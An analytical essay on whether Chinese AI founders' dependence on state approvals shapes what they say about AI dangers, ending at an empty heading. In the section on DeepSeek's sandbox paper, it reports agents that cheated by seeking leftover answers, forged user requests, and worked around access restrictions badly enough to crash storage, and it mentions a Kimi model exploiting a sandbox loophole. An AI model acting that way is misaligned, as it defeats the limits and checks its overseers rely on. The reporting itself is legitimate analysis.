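Officials who control filings, listings and exports could affect how a founder answers a question about human extinction in at least five ways, each of which would leave different evidence. They could tell the founder what to say. Company staff could cut a risky sentence from a speech, or the founder could leave it out unprompted. People inclined to say risky things might never get to run an AI company. And a founder could repeat an official warning in the hope of a reward.

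### Five routes from leverage to speech

A direct instruction should be the easiest to prove, because someone has to send it and someone else can leak it. Officials' orders to the Chinese media have leaked in large numbers. *China's Media Censorship* (Tai, 2014) analysed 1,403 secret directives and found that the propaganda authorities were banning fewer reports and guiding more of them. Officials might therefore ask an AI company's founder to promote an official message, and several executives might use the same phrases within days of each other. But far fewer people would know about a few calls to nine companies than about orders to the country's newsrooms, so the apparent lack of leaked orders about AI risk is only moderate evidence that there are none.

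Dependence on approvals could change what an executive says through internal clearance, in which a press officer, lawyer or Party secretary reads the speech before the executive gives it. Drafts, emails and former employees could reveal this. One sign visible from outside would be a founder speaking much more bluntly in a long unscripted interview than in a keynote. If a draft had a sentence crossed out, researchers would still need evidence that the editor was worried about officials rather than customers or investors.

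Self-censorship leaves no message and often no draft as evidence, but it can show up as a difference between what people say in private and in public. The China scholar Perry Link gives an example in his 2002 essay *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, available on ChinaFile. Gordon Chang, a lawyer who had spent years introducing American businesses to China, described colleagues who privately called the economy corrupt and full of bad loans, while banks and other businesses published bland, optimistic analyses. Researchers could look for a similar difference between what an AI founder says in interviews and at closed meetings, if anyone who attended the meetings were willing to talk.

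People may also speak more freely once the authorities have nothing left to withhold. Chen and Han (2025) studied a crackdown in May 2019, when China blocked several influential British and American news sites. Compared with outlets whose access had not changed, the blocked ones became more negative about China and reported more often on sensitive topics such as human rights. Their economic news and opinion articles showed no such effect. The shift is consistent with the outlets having held back to keep their Chinese readers, although Chen and Han also consider whether the blocked outlets had fewer resources or a different readership afterwards. The equivalent for AI would be a founder who gives up on the Chinese market and then starts talking about AI catastrophe.

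The state's preferences can also affect who becomes or stays a leader. *Does Ideology Influence Hiring in China?* reports two randomised experiments in which companies in strategically important industries such as AI penalised support for Western democracy the most. If similar preferences affect promotions and funding, the people at the top may be sincere when they say little about danger. Their private remarks would then match their public ones, and evidence of the effect would come from the careers of outspoken people who lost their posts or couldn't raise money. The effect is probably weaker for founders, who appoint themselves, than for hired chief executives. Support for Western democracy is also far more sensitive in China than concern about AI.

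Finally, the state can reward executives for repeating the official position. Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, argue that Chinese technology companies now adopt the state's priorities before anyone tells them to. They describe *biaotai*, executives' public declarations of support, as a practical condition for subsidised computing power, public contracts and approvals. In March 2025, for example, Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics companies vouchers for training models, worth nearly 200 million yuan ($27 million) in total.

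But Nye and Sun do not show that any company got a voucher because of what its executives said. In one of their examples, the government may have been following the company. DeepSeek released its models openly more than a year before the government promised, in March 2026, to support open-source AI. Better evidence would be cases in which executives repeated a new official phrase soon after it appeared and their companies then received something that quieter competitors did not.

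### Weighing a sentence against a delay

A simple model makes the incentives easier to see. An executive makes a statement if

B > p × C

where B is the benefit of making it, p is the chance of official displeasure as the executive perceives it, and C is the cost of the delayed approval that would follow. B might include attracting researchers who care about safety, or just the satisfaction of saying what one believes. Dividing both sides by C gives a threshold: the executive speaks if p is below B/C.

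All the numbers in this example are invented. A start-up founder values the chance to warn a conference about extinction at 4 million yuan, and a three-month delay to the company's next model would cost 200 million. Giving the warning is worthwhile only if the chance that it causes the delay is below 4/200, or 2%. A founder who puts that chance at 1% expects to lose 2 million yuan and gives the warning, while one who puts it at 5% expects to lose 10 million and has good reason to keep quiet, despite being 95% sure that no delay would follow.

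| Invented case | B (million yuan) | p | C (million yuan) | Expected cost (million yuan) | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing pending, low perceived risk | 4 | 1% | 200 | 2 | Yes |
| Filing pending, higher perceived risk | 4 | 5% | 200 | 10 | No |
| Nothing pending | 4 | 5% | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Filing pending, risk unknown | 4 | 0.5% or 7.5%, equally likely | 200 | 8 | No |
| Four filings to come | 4 | 1% each time | 200 each time | 8 | No |
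| Repeating an official warning | 7 | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | Yes |

If B is zero or negative, the founder stays quiet even when p is zero, so the state's leverage doesn't explain the silence. Outsiders can sometimes estimate C because they know roughly which approvals a company is waiting for, but they rarely know B.

In this version, officials don't respond to what people say. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models an authority that adjusts its penalties as people decide how much dissent to express. For any population, some policy produces complete self-censorship. But an authority that starts with a moderate policy and adjusts it step by step may reach that point slowly, or never, if enough people are willing to accept punishment early on. If this carries over to AI, the first few founders to speak out matter a great deal, because officials learn from them how much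 resistance a harsher policy would meet.

### When nobody knows the limits

In practice an executive doesn't know p. The CAC has wide discretion over filings and doesn't publish refusals, so there is no record from which to estimate it.

Suppose the start-up's founder thinks officials are equally likely not to mind talk of extinction, which would make p 0.5%, or to mind it a lot, which would make p 7.5%. The average is 4%, so the expected cost is 8 million yuan and the founder keeps quiet. If officials had announced that they didn't mind, the expected cost would have been 1 million yuan and the founder would have spoken. Uncertainty can therefore keep people quiet even when no official wants them to be. This is hard to correct, because a founder who doesn't raise the subject won't find out that it was safe.

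Vagueness can also have the opposite effect. A founder who cares more about the issue, and values the warning at 10 million yuan, would speak under a vague rule with an expected cost of 8 million. A clear ban would raise that cost to 15 million and stop the speech. Vague limits thus silence mildly motivated people but leave some determined people willing to speak, unless the latter assume the worst.

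Link thinks people tend to assume the worst. In his ChinaFile essay he compares Chinese censorship to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier, which rarely moves because everyone below adjusts to it. He argues that the authorities keep accusations vague on purpose, for four reasons. A vague accusation frightens more people and makes each of them cautious about more things. It helps interrogators, who can tell a prisoner to confess without revealing what they already know. It also lets leaders punish whomever they like and cite a rule afterwards. After the arrests of two Chinese-born sociologists in 2001, one young professor in the West cancelled a research trip even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic was dangerous, but she didn't know which topics were. The Taipei Times (2024) quoted Link as saying that "the less one knows, the more they would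 self-censor".

Link relies on stories, mostly about scholars, and admits that the effect is hard to measure because it happens in private and sometimes unnoticed. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) ask what keeps most journalists and lawyers in line when official punishment, prison and violence affect far fewer than 1% of them. Part of their answer is "control parables", their term for cautionary stories about people who went too far. Colleagues tell them to explain why something is dangerous, often guessing at what the authorities objected to. New rules with unclear wording lead to more of these stories. One punishment can therefore raise p in the minds of thousands of people, including some whom officials would have left alone.

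The cautionary example Chinese technology executives know best is probably Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and the payments company Ant. On 24 October 2020 he told a Shanghai summit, with senior regulators in attendance, that China's financial regulation stifled innovation. Ten days later, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's $37 billion listing, two days before trading was due to start. Zhai, Zhu and Leng (2020), in *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO*, report that half of the dozen people they interviewed said the speech triggered a major escalation. But regulators were already tightening their oversight of Ant, and some in the industry had known details of strict new lending rules for weeks. Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, suggest that Ma may only have hastened the inevitable. The case shows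 that a company can lose approval for a huge listing days after its founder offends officials. However, Ant might not have listed even if Ma had kept quiet, and because he was attacking the regulators' own work, his case doesn't establish that officials would punish a warning about AI.

Other founders took the case as a warning. In Bloomberg Law's *Jack Ma Crackdown Casts a Chill on China's Tech Entrepreneurs* (March 2021), one founder in Ma's home province no longer hoped for success on Alibaba's scale because it might attract the government's attention. Another, who ran a robotics business, had stopped speaking in public. The second account is unusually direct evidence of self-censorship, though it comes from only one anonymous person. According to OPB's *To instill confidence, China tries to reassure private entrepreneurs of support* (2025), a handshake with Xi in February 2025 signalled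 Ma's rehabilitation, more than four years after the speech.

The heads of well-known AI companies have more reason for caution than most people. In 2017 the political scientist Margaret Roberts told the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that censors use fear selectively against high-profile people such as journalists, academics and anyone with a large online following. For ordinary users, the authorities also rely on making information harder to find or burying it under other material.

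The risk also depends on what an executive criticizes. Shao's *The Dilemma of Criticism*, a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, found that censors tend to block challenges to the Party's leading role but tolerate complaints about the government's performance. They were far more likely to censor criticism that combined the two. Censors would probably tolerate a founder saying that nobody knows how to control advanced AI, but adding that the Party can't be trusted to manage it would be much more dangerous.

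Some people also respond to vague limits by testing them. *Lessons from China's Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression*, a book review in The New Republic, describes Chinese internet users who gain limited freedom this way. An AI founder could do the same by raising loss of control at a small academic workshop and then, if no one complains, at a larger event.

### Repeated filings and official warnings

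A company that expects to file again has more to lose from a remark. Suppose the start-up plans to file four substantially new models over the next two years, and officials who disliked the founder's speech might hold up any of them. If the risk of a delay is 1% for each filing, the expected cost of speaking rises from 2 million yuan to 8 million, and a founder who would have spoken with one filing ahead now keeps quiet.

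That assumes officials will remember the interview for a long time. If the risk halved with each filing, the total would be 3.75 million, just below the 4 million benefit, and the founder would speak. A filing that goes through smoothly after a frank interview also gives the founder a reason to lower the estimate of p. A share listing mostly happens once, so the securities regulator has much less to withhold afterward, but the CAC can still delay the company's next model.

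Official warnings about loss of control change both sides of the inequality. A founder who warns of a danger the CAC has already described runs little risk, perhaps 0.1%, and may earn some goodwill. If that goodwill is worth 3 million yuan, B rises to 7 million and the expected cost falls to 0.2 million. Even a founder who doesn't believe the warning, and would otherwise gain nothing by speaking, would have a net gain of 2.8 million.

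A general warning in the official wording is therefore weak evidence of what an executive believes. The calculation is different for a warning about the company's own model, where p may still be 5%. If executives follow these incentives, official concern about AI will lead them to give many general warnings but few about their own models.

In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a 2024 commentary by Arcesati and Creemers on four Chinese documents, Rogier Creemers observes that risk management comes first where AI might threaten the regime, for instance through undesirable content. One of the documents, an article by two academics, also discusses crime, mass unemployment and military uses. An executive can therefore find several politically safe dangers to mention without bringing up extinction.

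### Political language in company reports

The most closely related quantitative research is about companies' political language in general. *Public Displays of Alignment* (Mueller, Wen and Wu, 2025) measures how closely Chinese companies' language matches the state's. The match has become much closer over time and is closest among state-owned companies and in strategic sectors. *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost* (Azpúrua, 2025) dates the start of the shift to 2015.

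SCCEI's *Public Displays of Alignment* (2025), the abstract of a Stanford seminar by Wen, sets out three possible explanations:

- The words are cheap talk and commit the company to nothing.
- The company is seeking benefits.
- The words work as insurance: the company commits itself to the Party's interests, and the Party refrains from seizing its assets.

When events damaged the Party's reputation, the shares of companies whose language closely matched the Party's fell further than others, which suggests that investors did not dismiss that language as empty talk. These companies are also less profitable on average, whereas they should be more profitable if they were mainly seeking benefits. Companies also move closer to the Party's language after regulatory inspections, when they have most to fear. The researchers conclude that insurance is a central motive. The profitability result is the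 weakest evidence for this, because struggling companies may need more political favour.

The finding about inspections can be tested on AI companies. If DeepSeek and Moonshot behave like the companies in the study, their public language should have moved closer to the official line in the months after the CAC reportedly began investigating them in September 2026.

Yue, Zheng and Mao reach a different conclusion about the audience in *Firms' Rhetorical Nationalism*. They analysed more than 41,000 annual reports of listed Chinese companies from 2000 to 2020. To build lists of nationalist terms, they used software that learns which words occur in similar contexts. Managers' use of these terms when discussing results nearly doubled. The terms were more common in companies that sold to consumers or had many individual investors, and the researchers found no evidence that companies dependent on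 subsidies used them more. Companies that used more nationalist language were more profitable the following year, mainly in the domestic market.

The two studies measure different things, since a company can praise the nation without echoing the Party. Even so, Yue and colleagues give a good reason not to assume that all official-sounding statements are meant for officials. For example, a founder who says AI will revive the nation may be talking to customers.

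Some private companies have written political commitments into their charters, which goes further than putting them in a report. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examined a policy launched in 2015 that required state-owned companies to write a larger role for the Party into their charters. By 2018, about 10% of listed state-owned companies had not done so, while nearly 6% of listed private companies had adopted such clauses although they didn't have to. SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance* adds that this was most common among private companies with politically connected directors.

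*Slogans or Stance?* (Gong and Sun, 2026) is useful reading for anyone who wants to measure executives' views on AI risk by counting words. It uses 80 speeches from between 2018 and 2021, mostly by leaders of centrally run state-owned companies. One slogan about cultivating world-class enterprises appeared in 44 of them. The collection includes speeches by two different leaders for 24 companies, and two speeches by the same leader for five. A method that captures what leaders think should find bigger differences between speeches by different leaders of a company than between speeches by the same leader.

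A standard topic model, which sorts words into themes, failed this test. A keyword count did better, but its scores rose when Gong and Sun rewrote concrete passages as slogans. An AI language model did best, with a gap of 1.09 standard deviations between the two groups. The gap fell to 0.43 when Gong and Sun removed differences in speaking style. With only five same-leader pairs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

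Their rule for spotting slogans is also useful for statements about AI. A paragraph is a slogan if it could be moved unchanged into another company's speech and still read naturally. "We attach great importance to AI safety" is a slogan by this rule in any country.

### Four predictions and a rival account

If dependence on approvals shapes what executives say, their statements should change after official positions do. Warnings about loss of control should become more common after Xi and the CAC gave theirs in 2025, and should use similar terms. Timing alone can't show that dependence is the cause, because a striking new model could alarm officials and executives at once. Chinese experts also don't always wait for permission to give such warnings. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua University, telling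 a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. His example is limited evidence about executives, because a professor has no model to file and Zhang was also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

Executives would be expected to say less while their companies await approvals. Because some founders talk much more than others, the best test is to compare what the same founder says before, during and after an application. Securities lawyers complicate this comparison because they also tell executives to keep quiet around a share sale. When the Ant story broke in 2020, the finance company Lufax, which had just listed in New York, declined to comment because it was in a legal quiet period. If a founder stops giving interviews altogether, legal advice is enough to explain it. It is better evidence of political caution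 if the founder keeps promoting the company's products but no longer mentions their dangers, though a nervous investment bank could have the same effect.

If dependence on approvals makes executives cautious, technical papers and share prospectuses should include more about danger than speeches do. Papers have a small, specialised readership, and Link noted in 2002 that the authorities gave academic journals more latitude for that reason. Leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus can harm the company, so silence is less safe there than in a speech. But prospectuses everywhere list more dangers than chief executives mention on stage, so the gap would have to be wider at Chinese companies than at American ones to be much evidence of state influence.

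Open disagreement should be more likely while a policy is undecided, because there is no official line to contradict and an argument might still change the outcome. According to Logogram, Chinese scientists have considerable leeway until the leadership reaches a clear opinion. In 2023 Huang Tiejun, of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed an international open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. People in freer countries also argue less once a decision is made, because there is less point in arguing. Better evidence of state pressure would be critics who went quiet after clearly losing an argument they still cared about.

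Another explanation is that Chinese executives say less about catastrophe because they think it is less likely. On this account, their models are weaker than the best American ones, so they have seen fewer alarming results in their own laboratories. This explanation is reasonable, and its predictions differ from those of the explanation based on dependence on approvals.

| Comparison | If dependence on approvals matters | If weaker models explain it |
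|---|---|---|
| When warnings increase | After officials change their position | After the company's own models improve |
| Before and during an application | Fewer warnings during it | No change |
| Papers and speeches | Papers show more concern | Both show little concern |
| Private and public remarks | More concern in private | About the same |
| Disagreement over policy | Fades once officials decide | Depends on what the models can do |

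The rival account also predicts a lag. If a Chinese company's models were eight months behind an American competitor's, its founder should sound roughly as worried as the competitor's chief executive did eight months earlier. Under this account, the founder could still worry about the American models in the meantime.

Both explanations could be partly right, and they might be hard to separate in one person, since Link observes that people who live with a taboo for long enough come to find it natural. Their predictions differ most clearly in the weeks before a company launches a much stronger model, when its founder has both the company's most alarming test results yet and a filing pending at the CAC. The founder should sound more worried than usual under the rival account, but be unusually quiet if approvals matter more.

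## What company leaders have said about AI dangers

Testing these predictions requires dated statements, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made very few in public. The evidence on his company consists mainly of a researcher's remarks at a conference, a leaked transcript and a technical paper. The evidence on Zhipu is an internal memo and a listing document, and the evidence on Moonshot is a statement about how it trained a model. No chief executive warns of an AI catastrophe in any of these sources.

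The evidence in this comparison does not cover the heads of Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax, or Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. They may have spoken about AI dangers elsewhere.

### DeepSeek's absent founder

In February 2025 the state broadcaster briefly showed Liang at a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders. The official account did not quote him, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). Nobody from DeepSeek appeared in public again for almost nine months, and the company skipped China's big technology conferences, according to a Reuters report carried by RTHK, *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). In April 2026 Liang still rarely appeared in public, and Digital Today described a senior researcher, Chen Deli, as the company's new public face.

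Liang's silence began before the meeting with Xi, so the meeting does not explain why it began. The Star reported that he gave no interviews and made no public comments in the month after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world, and the meeting took place late in that month.

DeepSeek had given interviews before early 2025, but Liang then stopped talking publicly, even about the company's successes. The reason could be political, since DeepSeek had just become a national symbol and reports of travel restrictions on AI executives followed in March. Liang may also have disliked being famous. Since he went quiet on all subjects, it is hard to argue that he was avoiding AI dangers in particular.

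### Chen Deli's warning about jobs

Chen ended the silence on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the government organises. He shared the stage with the chief executives of five other technology companies. He got an easy question about DeepSeek's global success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress.

He answered that AI could be a great help to people in the short term, but might threaten jobs within five to ten years as it became good enough to do some of their work. Within 10 to 20 years it could take over the rest, and society could face a "massive challenge". Technology companies would then have to act as a "defender". He was very positive about the technology but viewed "the impact it could have on society negatively".

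Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* said this sounded like "the literal party line", partly because Xi had called for a global AI body about a week earlier. The resemblance is loose. Xi had proposed an institution, while Chen predicted that machines could do all human work within 20 years, which a government worried about employment might not want to hear at its own conference. Chen's reported remarks also did not mention loss of control, which he could have raised if he were trying to echo the regulator, since the CAC had published a warning about it that September.

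DeepSeek doesn't seem to have suffered for the speech, since state-backed investors bought into the company the following year. That is mild evidence that officials tolerate talk of AI's social harms. But Chen is a researcher, and his words commit DeepSeek to less than Liang's would, so sending him may have been the cautious choice.

### What Liang told investors

A long statement by Liang did become public in July 2026, apparently against his wishes. It was a transcript of an online meeting with investors, dated 20 May, during DeepSeek's first funding round. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, published the text but warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, that software had transcribed it without separating the speakers, and that names and numbers might be wrong. On the same day, 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek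 had vouched for the content. The transcript is therefore probably genuine, though not reliable word for word.

Liang described AI progress as a staircase. He said models had learned to reason step by step and were now learning to act as agents, which carry out tasks by using tools and running commands. Next would come continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends, then models that improve themselves, and finally robots.

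Many AI safety researchers think self-improving AI is one of the most likely routes to loss of control, because each version could be harder to understand and correct than the one before. Liang presented it as the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In the English extracts in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says that the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one. He expects progress to become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research, and he sees no limit yet.

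Nobody in those extracts asks about danger, and Liang doesn't bring it up. He talks a good deal about financial restraint elsewhere in the meeting. DeepSeek could charge more, but it sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months, and it gives its models away. Momentum Works published only selected answers and called parts of the transcript sensitive, so danger may have come up in the parts it left out.

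If fear of officials kept Liang from talking about AI risk in public, he would likely have said more about it in private, where he was frank about other awkward subjects. He reportedly discussed DeepSeek's reliance on American Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States, and he told investors that the government wouldn't give him "a single cent". He could presumably have mentioned loss of control of AI too. The simplest explanation for why he didn't is that he didn't think it was worth the investors' time.

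This test has two problems. A founder raising 50 billion yuan has a strong commercial reason not to dwell on catastrophe. A national AI investment fund also took part in the round, so someone from the state may have been listening to the meeting.

Days after the leaked transcript spread, DeepSeek told prospective investors in its second funding round that it was suspending the deal, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. People familiar with the matter said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. DeepSeek had hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan. Fan and Li mention no pressure from officials, and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* notes that Yicai, a state-owned outlet, had itself reported the remarks. State media would have been unlikely to report them if the authorities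 had already declared the subject off limits.

Liang was apparently willing to delay a very large investment over a loss of privacy, which makes personal preference a more believable reason for his silence since 2025. His frustration could still have been partly political, since he had just told investors that China is behind and may have worried about who else would read his remarks.

### A paper about untrustworthy agents

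In September 2026 Liang was listed last among more than 100 authors on a much more specific paper. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the rest of the system, and a single unit of DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes a day.

Huang and colleagues list "Agent execution is untrustworthy" among seven properties of this work that the system has to cope with. They mean that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other parts of the system. Their examples come from DeepSeek's own operations. Some agents searched for leftover answers instead of solving the task, and some tried to forge requests from users. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged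 the storage system badly enough to force a shutdown. Other agents accidentally crashed machines with ordinary commands.

Huang and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism can prevent all such misbehaviour. They say their own access controls mainly stop agents from cheating and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

An agent working around a limit people have set is a small example of the behaviour that worries researchers who study loss of control. But DeepSeek's engineers noticed it and tightened the controls, so nobody lost control in a way that could cause a catastrophe. The harms in the paper are spoiled test results and broken machines.

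Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites the paper as a blunt warning and as evidence that Chinese companies are aware of the risks. The second point is fair, but "warning" is a bit strong for a sentence explaining to other engineers why a platform needs access controls. Liang's place at the end of a list of over 100 names shows only that he was content to be associated with the work.

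DeepSeek did discuss the subject publicly, though, in an English-language paper that anyone can read. In China, *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题* (刘, 2026) singled out the passage on misbehaviour as one of the more interesting parts and explained it to Yicai's readers. A week later, The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reported, based on research documents and experts, that agents running on Chinese models had learned to deceive, evade restrictions and hide their failures.

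### Tang Jie's memo

In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote in an internal company memo that the most advanced AI should stay broadly accessible and not belong to a select few. He argued that real security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the memo.

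People who want to restrict open models usually worry that criminals could download a powerful one and remove its safeguards. Tang answers that a model many people can examine is safer than one that a few people control. This argument works well for flaws that outsiders can find and help fix, but less well for deliberate misuse, because no one can recall a model from people who have already downloaded it.

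Tang's timing was bold. Zhipu had taken part in talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models, and news of those talks had just come out, so he was disagreeing with an option his own government was still considering. According to the theory, disagreement should be safest before the government has decided.

He also had a business to protect, since Zhipu had released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and sell services on. In May, Liang had told investors that Zhipu's openness felt forced while DeepSeek's was sincere, and that DeepSeek would keep releasing its strongest models openly. The founders of two leading companies therefore favoured openness in the months when officials were discussing limits, but neither offered that view in a public speech. One founder's view became public through a memo seen by Bloomberg, and the other's through a leak.

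The theory also predicts that critics go quiet once officials have decided against them. Tang's case can't test this, because officials hadn't decided against him on the point he cared about. The draft export rules of October offered new open releases an automatic licence.

### What Zhipu told its shareholders

When Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong, it had to list its risks for investors, and it included regulation among them. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), Zhipu's listing document described a substantial burden from half a dozen or more sets of AI rules, which made the company a gatekeeper against information that the government considers illegal. Zhipu said it could not promise that regulators would always find it compliant, and that this "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

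Zhipu named Chinese regulation as a danger to its business even though it needed the securities regulator's acceptance for the same share sale. This is more candid about the state than anything in the other statements. Dependence on officials evidently doesn't stop a company from disclosing a risk when the law requires it.

Those passages concern compliance. They don't show whether Zhipu also warned investors about misuse or loss of control, or how MiniMax handled the same duty in its own prospectus. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic's prospectus raised existential dangers, but different laws complicate the comparison. A Californian law requires companies such as Anthropic to plan for AI that escapes human control or kills many people. If a Chinese prospectus has pages on censorship and a line on catastrophe, that might only reflect what Chinese regulators can punish.

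### Moonshot's statement on cyberattacks

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

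Moonshot spoke about a danger of its own product when it had a lot to lose. It was waiting for permission to list in Hong Kong, and the CAC had reportedly begun investigating it a month earlier. If pending approvals made companies avoid discussing AI dangers, Moonshot would probably have released the model and said nothing about hacking.

However, it described a danger that it had reduced, which is much more comfortable to announce than one that remains. A week earlier, the Commerce Ministry had proposed banning exports of AI that writes malicious code, so a company with foreign customers had good reason to tell officials that its model was now worse at hacking. American customers might have welcomed the news too, because Frontier Security, an American company, had said that the earlier Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test.

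The published draft can't have prompted Moonshot's decision on the removal, because a week is too short to filter the data, train a model and test it. Moonshot may have learned about the draft earlier, through the ministry's consultations. Or it may have been worried about misuse, which is the reason it gave.

### Talk of self-improvement without alarm

Others share Liang's goal of self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) gives both examples in *Trump on superintelligence*, and has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If that is right, it would explain much of what their leaders say, because someone who expects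 AI to become a very good colleague will worry about jobs, as Chen does, and has less reason to worry about extinction.

Liang told investors that AI could certainly surpass people within a certain range, giving Go as an example, but that it might also have limits nobody can see yet.

American AI leaders have written at length about their fears. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares fourteen of them and asks whether the leaders of China's labs are writing the same kind of essay. His short answer is no. But long personal essays about the fate of humanity are something of a custom among American AI executives, and a Chinese founder could share the worry without writing one.

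### How the statements fit the predictions

| Speaker | Date | Setting and audience | What the speaker said | Official business known to be open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | 7 November 2025 | State-organised conference in Wuzhen | AI could take over all human work within 20 years | None |
| Zhipu | By January 2026 | Listing document for investors | AI rules are a burden, and regulators may find the company in breach | Hong Kong listing |
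| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 20 May 2026 | Closed online meeting with investors | AI will speed up AI research; the English extracts mention no danger | None |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | July 2026 | Internal memo | Openness makes AI safer than barriers do | Talks on limiting foreign access |
| Liang and over 100 co-authors, DeepSeek | September 2026 | Technical paper | Agents are untrustworthy and can damage systems | Reported CAC investigation; early preparations for a Shanghai listing |
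| Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | Model release | It removed cyberattack material from training | Hong Kong listing; reported CAC investigation |

Four of the six statements came while the company was known to have a matter pending with officials. This is only weak evidence against the idea that pending approvals keep leaders quiet, because the companies had such matters pending for much of the period. If that was the case two-thirds of the time, we would expect four of six statements to fall in those months by chance. The last column may also be incomplete, because a model filing becomes public only after the CAC accepts it, so Chen could have spoken while a filing was pending.

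A cleaner test would follow one founder before, during and after an application, but that isn't possible yet. Only Liang appears twice in the table, and he shared one of those entries with more than 100 co-authors.

The prediction about channels fits the evidence better. All four statements made while official business was pending were written documents. The only live public remarks came from Chen, a researcher, when no official business was known to be pending. DeepSeek's paper also describes what its agents do wrong far more precisely than Chen did on stage. One would expect this if leaders are franker with small, specialised audiences, but one would also expect it from engineers anywhere, who describe faults in papers rather than speeches. The paper also came ten months after Chen's speech, when DeepSeek had more capable agents and presumably more misbehaviour to report.

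The evidence on timing is poor. Chen spoke about two months after the CAC's framework of September 2025, which fits the prediction that executives' warnings follow official ones, but he warned about a different danger. None of the six statements is a general warning about loss of control in official language, which should have been the safest kind to give. Executives may have given many such warnings elsewhere, especially at the companies missing from the table, but DeepSeek and Zhipu had good opportunities to give one and talked about something else.

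The theory seems wrong, or at least incomplete, on one point. It predicted few statements about the dangers of a company's own models, but the two most concrete statements in the table are about such dangers. Both came with a remedy: DeepSeek had tightened its access controls, and Moonshot had filtered its data. Officials deciding on an approval would probably react quite differently to a company that says its model is dangerous than to one that says how its model was dangerous and what it did in response. If so, dependence on approvals would affect how companies present a danger more than whether they mention it. With only two cases, this is a guess worth testing.

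The rival explanation, that Chinese leaders worry less because their models are weaker, fits DeepSeek fairly well. The company wrote about misbehaving agents after its own agents had misbehaved. Liang also seems no more worried in private than in public, as far as the extracts show. The explanation fits Chen less well, because he was already pessimistic about society in 2025, when DeepSeek had gone most of a year without a major new model. But a person can expect mass unemployment without having seen anything alarming in the laboratory.

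Six statements from three companies are enough to reject the strongest version of the idea, that leaders who need something from officials dare not mention AI's harms at all. They don't let us detect a weaker effect, such as a founder who would otherwise have given three frank interviews but gave none. The table includes nobody from Alibaba or ByteDance, so it also can't show whether leaders of large companies with state shareholders are more guarded than start-up founders.

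## How Chinese companies answered the American calls to slow down

Those six statements are hard to compare because they came in different months and answered different questions. September 2026 allows a better comparison, because within a few days AI companies in the United States and China faced the same public question of whether to slow down. The Chinese government reacted within two days, so Chinese executives who spoke after that knew roughly what officials thought.

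Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei (a post its deputy chairs hold in turn), answered on the record on 17 September. He wanted Chinese developers to go faster because, he said, Chinese AI might still be too weak to reveal the dangers Americans were describing. The state's own spokespeople and newspapers had been saying almost the opposite. Other Chinese executives may have answered less prominently, so Xu's answer can't be taken as the whole industry's.

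### Two proposals in one essay

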